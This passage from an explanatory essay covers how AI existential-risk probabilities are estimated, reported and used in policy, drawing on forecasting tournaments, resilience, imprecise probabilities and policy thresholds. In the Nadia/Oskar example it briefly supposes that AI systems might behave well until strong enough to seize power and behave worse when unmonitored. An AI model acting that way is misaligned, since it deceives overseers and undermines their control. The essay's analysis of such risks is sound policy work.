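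The superforecasters changed their forecasts more than the experts did, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. In spring 2026, their median date for AI to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Both groups expected AI to reach that success rate on tasks that take a person about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. In May, before the survey closed, METR measured a model at just over three hours.

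Well-known individual forecasters have changed direction more than once. Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. Of the forecasters in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, only Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may all have responded sensibly to the same news or followed each other.

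## Reporting the estimate and deciding what it can support

A minister who hears that "experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%" doesn't know what counts as extinction, when it would happen, how many experts answered or how much they disagreed. A fuller report of the same figure might read:

> In the 2022 tournament, 29 AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. These probabilities were not conditional on when advanced AI will arrive or what governments will do. The experts had seen a list of earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. Four months of discussion hardly changed the group's answers. Superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%.

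Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) cite this spread in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* as a reason to keep such figures out of policy. But they also want forecasters to publish their reasoning and the evidence they considered, and they praise the tournament for doing so.

An average of differing estimates leaves out the reasons behind them, and the minister needs those reasons because she may be able to judge them herself. During the search for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team thought there was a 95% chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put the chance at 60%. When President Obama asked why the estimates differed, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after a run of successes, while his own work on Iraq's weapons had made him wary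 of circumstantial evidence (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*).

Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report three things alongside a probability: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people disagree, and how much further study might change the estimate. To test whether officials use this information, they gave 223 national security professionals three hypothetical decisions, such as whether to raid a compound where rebels might be holding hostages. They randomly varied the probability and each of the three statements, and all four affected the answers. When the analysts said that more investigation could change their assessment, the officials preferred to wait, whether or not the analysts agreed. When the analysts said that more investigation was unlikely to change it, the officials were more inclined to wait if the analysts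 disagreed (5.0 on a seven-point scale) than if they agreed (4.3). The experiment doesn't show that the extra information led to better decisions.

### How easily the estimate would move

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses with a coin that has never been tossed and may be biased. The sensible estimate for heads is 50% for both, but the estimate for the tested coin is more *resilient*, meaning that new evidence would change it less. If we start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, one more head moves the estimate for the tested coin from 50% to 50.5%, while a first head moves the estimate for the untested coin from 50% to 67%.

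Two people can give the same estimate of existential risk but differ in how much they expect further research to change it. Leila and Mikkel both put the risk from AI at 10%. Leila has studied the question for years and expects her estimate to be between 9% and 11% after another year's work. Mikkel has just started and thinks that after a year's work his estimate will be either 1% or 50%. To be consistent with his current estimate of 10%, he has to give about an 18% chance to ending up at 50%. If they have to act today and want the same things, they should make the same choice. If they can wait, Mikkel has a good reason to find out more first, and Leila doesn't.

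The bin Laden case shows how this affects timing. In autumn 2010 Obama asked for more evidence about the compound. By spring 2011 officials had no practical way left to get it, and the people inside might leave at any time, so he ordered the raid although his advisers still disagreed about the probability. In 2007, by contrast, President Bush decided not to attack a suspected Syrian reactor, although his officials were almost certain that it was part of a weapons programme. He decided this partly because the reactor was years from producing material for a bomb and they could keep watching it.

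*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2023) recommends stating resilience along with the number. A forecaster might say "12%, but I expect five more hours of work to move me by about six points". She can then do the five hours of work and see whether she was right. She could also give a range for what she thinks a panel of superforecasters would say.

Many people round their estimates instead. According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, some experts think that being explicit about their uncertainty conveys more precision than they have. Lewis replies that rounding throws away information without telling anyone how uncertain the forecaster is. Rounding errors also build up when we multiply probabilities. If we round the probability of each of Carlsmith's six steps to the nearest 10%, his overall estimate of 5.1% becomes 4.1% or 6.3%, depending on whether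 we round numbers ending in five down or up.

Resilience isn't always a good sign. Ben, who chose his 10% because it felt right, might also say that a year's reading wouldn't change it, because he has never let his reading affect it. Another forecaster may expect her estimate to stay the same only because no useful evidence will arrive soon. A forecaster who calls her estimate resilient should therefore say whether she has already taken in a lot of evidence or just doesn't expect to find more soon.

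### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor start from a government's duty to justify limits on freedom. A government that forbids a company to release an AI model has to justify this to people who may not share its fears. If the justification depends on a probability, the government has to explain where the probability came from, as a person giving odds on a horse race does not. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible grounds for such a probability, and argue that estimates of existential risk from AI have none of them.

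One basis for an estimate is past frequency. Insurers, for example, can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with extinct species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can learn little from these about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. We could count the deaths AI has caused so far, but titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably give a very low risk of extinction, and would describe today's technology instead of the future systems people worry about.

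A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones happen. Physics then gives a rough idea of how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a catastrophe. The nearest equivalent for AI is calculations of how much computing power it would take to match a human brain. These depend on assumptions that are much less well supported, and they don't address whether people would stay in control of the AI.

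The last ground is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she greatly overstates the rarest risks. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

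Those figures are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, which means most of the difference in their scores is luck. If they answer the same questions, much of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Only the 1,000 or so questions with a true probability below 1% affect the comparison. The objection still holds, because nobody has a record of 1,000 forecasts of events that rare.

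Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published numbers are guesses, and probably too high, since worried people are more likely to take up the subject. They think governments could do serious damage by acting on these numbers, because a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify drastic measures, including a halt to AI development.

A more mathematical argument, which appeared in online debate in 2026, tries to show that even perfect reasoners needn't agree. Suppose Nadia thinks that advanced AI systems will behave well until they are strong enough to take power, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 50%. Oskar thinks that companies and regulators will correct each fault as it appears, and puts it at 1%. Both expected the past few years to pass without a catastrophe, so those years give neither a reason to change their estimate. Even if they then saw evidence that they agreed was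 ten times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if one wasn't, Nadia would go to 91% and Oskar only to 9%.

Nadia and Oskar may also read the same news in opposite ways. If an AI system finds thousands of security flaws, Nadia may see a dangerous ability, while Oskar sees flaws that engineers can now repair. Astronomers who disagree about an asteroid's path, by contrast, can settle the matter with more observations because they agree about gravity.

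This argument holds only if the two theories make the same predictions about everything short of the catastrophe, and they may not. Nadia should expect some systems to behave worse when there are no signs of monitoring, and Oskar should expect that problem to shrink as companies work on it. If they agree in advance which result would favour whom, evidence can bring them closer, though perhaps not by much. In the 2023 project with sceptics and worried experts, the best question would have closed only about 5% of the gap. So we shouldn't expect agreement soon, but it doesn't follow that 50% and 1% are equally reasonable.

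### Why people state numbers anyway

Karger told 80,000 Hours that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, whether or not they say so. When politicians hold a hearing on the risks of AI, they assume the risks are big enough to matter, but they rarely say how big. He compares published risk estimates to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. These surveys give people a shared starting point and show how opinion changes over time.

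Every policy implies some view of the risk, but the view needn't be precise. A government that spends nothing on a hazard only has to believe that the risk is below the level that would justify spending.

Words also hide disagreements. Karger's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, pointed out that someone who calls AI risk "high" might mean 2%, because the consequences are so bad, or 40%, or 80%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people interpret numbers differently too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. But the experts could tell that she meant something different by "optimist" only because she gave a number.

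Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, adds that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves forecast that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. A reader of their essay similarly argued that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is also too uncertain to be confident that restrictions would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a government, but it doesn't make their forecast more reliable.

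Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, also gives an example of how using numbers can reveal a disagreement. One person puts the risk from AI at 1 in a million and another at 10%. Both say they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first would raise the estimate to 1 in 1,000, and the second to 10.2%. The second person's estimate barely changes because she already gives the attack an 80% chance, while the first gives it 1%.

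The first person's numbers break the weighted-average rule. Given her starting figures, her estimate can rise no higher than 1 in 10,000. Hickman calls the change tenfold, which would have been consistent, but it is a thousandfold. We can find the mistake only because the first person wrote her numbers down.

Karger partly agrees with the critics about how governments use forecasts. US intelligence agencies experimented with crowd forecasts that proved accurate, but didn't include them in their reports. Staff had little to gain from taking part, and decision-makers wanted explanations they could examine. He thinks that may have been a good thing. There are good reasons to ask people for numbers, but they don't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can show which numbers to trust.

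### Lower and upper bounds

One response is to stop asking for a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) describes a six-sided die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. He then asks how likely a star is on the next roll.

At least one of the six sides has a star, so the chance of a star is at least 17%. Two sides are blank, so at most four can have stars, and the chance is at most 67%. Lohn calls the lower figure *Belief*, which measures the evidence for an outcome, and the upper one *Plausibility*, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them measures ignorance. For a single figure, he suggests 1 in 3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. This assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible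 ones. If each hidden side is instead equally likely to be a star or a blank, the answer is 42%, but the bounds stay the same.

For AI, he proposes asking experts not only for the probability of the catastrophe but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Whatever neither set of evidence accounts for is treated as ignorance. He uses the 0.1% and 25% estimates from the 2023 project to illustrate what one might learn from the answers.

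| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Bounds | Single probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 17% | 33% | 50% | 17% to 67% | 33% |
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.05% to 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Worried experts | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 0.05% to 99.85% | 25% |

The figures for the two groups are invented, because nobody asked them these questions. They show that people can agree completely about the evidence for a catastrophe and still give very different probabilities, because they disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they know. (Lohn thinks that the real groups probably disagreed about both sides of the evidence.)

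Combining several people's answers is harder. Suppose one expert gives 15% and another 20%. If both treat the rest as ignorance, and their evidence is independent, the standard rule gives a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. If both treat the rest as evidence against a catastrophe, the same rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Another rule, which counts conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32% in this second case. Lohn calls this variety an important shortcoming. He also warns that experts are still trying to quantify something unknowable, and that they have had less practice at judging Belief than at judging probability.

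Some philosophers similarly describe a person's opinion as a range, or more exactly as a set of probabilities, which they call an *imprecise probability*. Their best-known example is an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue can explain both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. A range can explain them, because the chance of red is exactly 1 in 3 while the chance of blue is anywhere from 0 to 2 in 3, and these people are avoiding the bets with unknown odds.

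Ranges are less helpful when somebody has to make a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth buying if the risk is above 5%. If we know only that the risk is between 1% and 50%, either choice could be right. A government that always uses the upper bound will buy expensive protection against every hazard that nobody can rule out, while one that always uses the lower bound will do nothing until it has strong evidence, which may come too late. Using the midpoint, 25.5%, means going back to a single number.

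A person who uses ranges can also refuse a certain gain. Suppose she puts the chance of a treaty passing between 10% and 80%. Someone offers her a bet that wins $15 if it passes and loses $10 if it doesn't, and then a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Taking both would guarantee her $5. But the first bet has an expected loss if the chance is 10%, and the second has one if it is 80%, so a cautious rule lets her refuse both. The philosopher Adam Elga argues that no promising rule for choosing with ranges avoids this kind of problem. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga hasn't established his case. Even Bradley, whose preferred model of belief is a set of probabilities, describes his conclusions about decisions under severe uncertainty as "largely negative".

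### Finding where the decision changes

Hickman suggests asking policymakers what level of risk they would find unacceptable. We can then work backwards from the decision. If a policy costs *C*, removes a share *f* of the risk, and the catastrophe would do harm *L*, the policy is worthwhile when the risk is above

*C* / (*f* × *L*).

This is the policy's *threshold*. If the whole plausible range lies on one side of it, nobody needs to agree on an exact probability.

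Suppose a country of 50 million people is considering three international agreements on AI, each of which would fail unless the country joined. It values preventing a death at $5 million, so the loss of its whole population counts as $250 trillion. After reading the reports, its advisers agree that the risk of extinction from AI over the next ten years is between 0.05% and 5%.

| Agreement | Cost to the country | Share of the risk removed | Threshold | Decision |
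|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing and security rules | $5 billion | 10% | 0.02% | Join |
| Halt to the most advanced AI | $2.5 trillion | 50% | 2% | Depends on the estimate |
| Ban on nearly all AI | $15 trillion | 75% | 8% | Don't join |

The thresholds for the first and third agreements are outside the range, so the advisers can stop arguing about those two. They need a better estimate only for the halt. If their best single figure is 1%, the halt's expected benefit would be $1.25 trillion, half its cost, so they should reject it for now.

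Whether to pay for more research depends on how resilient the 1% estimate is. Suppose a year-long study has a 20% chance of raising it to 4% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.25%. At 4%, the halt would be worth $5 trillion, or $2.5 trillion more than it costs, so the study is worth 20% of that difference, or $500 billion, ignoring the delay. If the study could only move the estimate to 0.8% or 1.2%, the country would reject the halt either way, so the study would be worth nothing for this decision.

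The share of the risk that a policy removes is also a guess. If the testing rules removed only 1% of the risk, their threshold would be 0.2%, which is inside the range. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development makes a catastrophe more likely, the halt would be a mistake at any level of risk. The advisers should therefore give a range for each policy's effect as well as for the risk.

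Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible, which means policies with a threshold of zero. The testing rules would qualify if they also prevented $5 billion in losses from ordinary cybercrime. But a government that adopted only such policies would reject the halt even if the risk were 5%, when the halt would be worth $6.25 trillion and cost $2.5 trillion.

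The thresholds also depend on what the country counts as harm. The $250 trillion counts only harm to its present population. If the country also counts future generations and multiplies the harm by ten, the thresholds fall to 0.002%, 0.2% and 0.8%, and the ban is no longer ruled out. If it treats extinction as infinitely bad, every threshold is zero and any policy that reduces the risk even slightly is justified, whatever it costs. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Two ministers who agree on the range of 0.05% to 5% can therefore still disagree about the ban, and a better forecast may not settle their disagreement.
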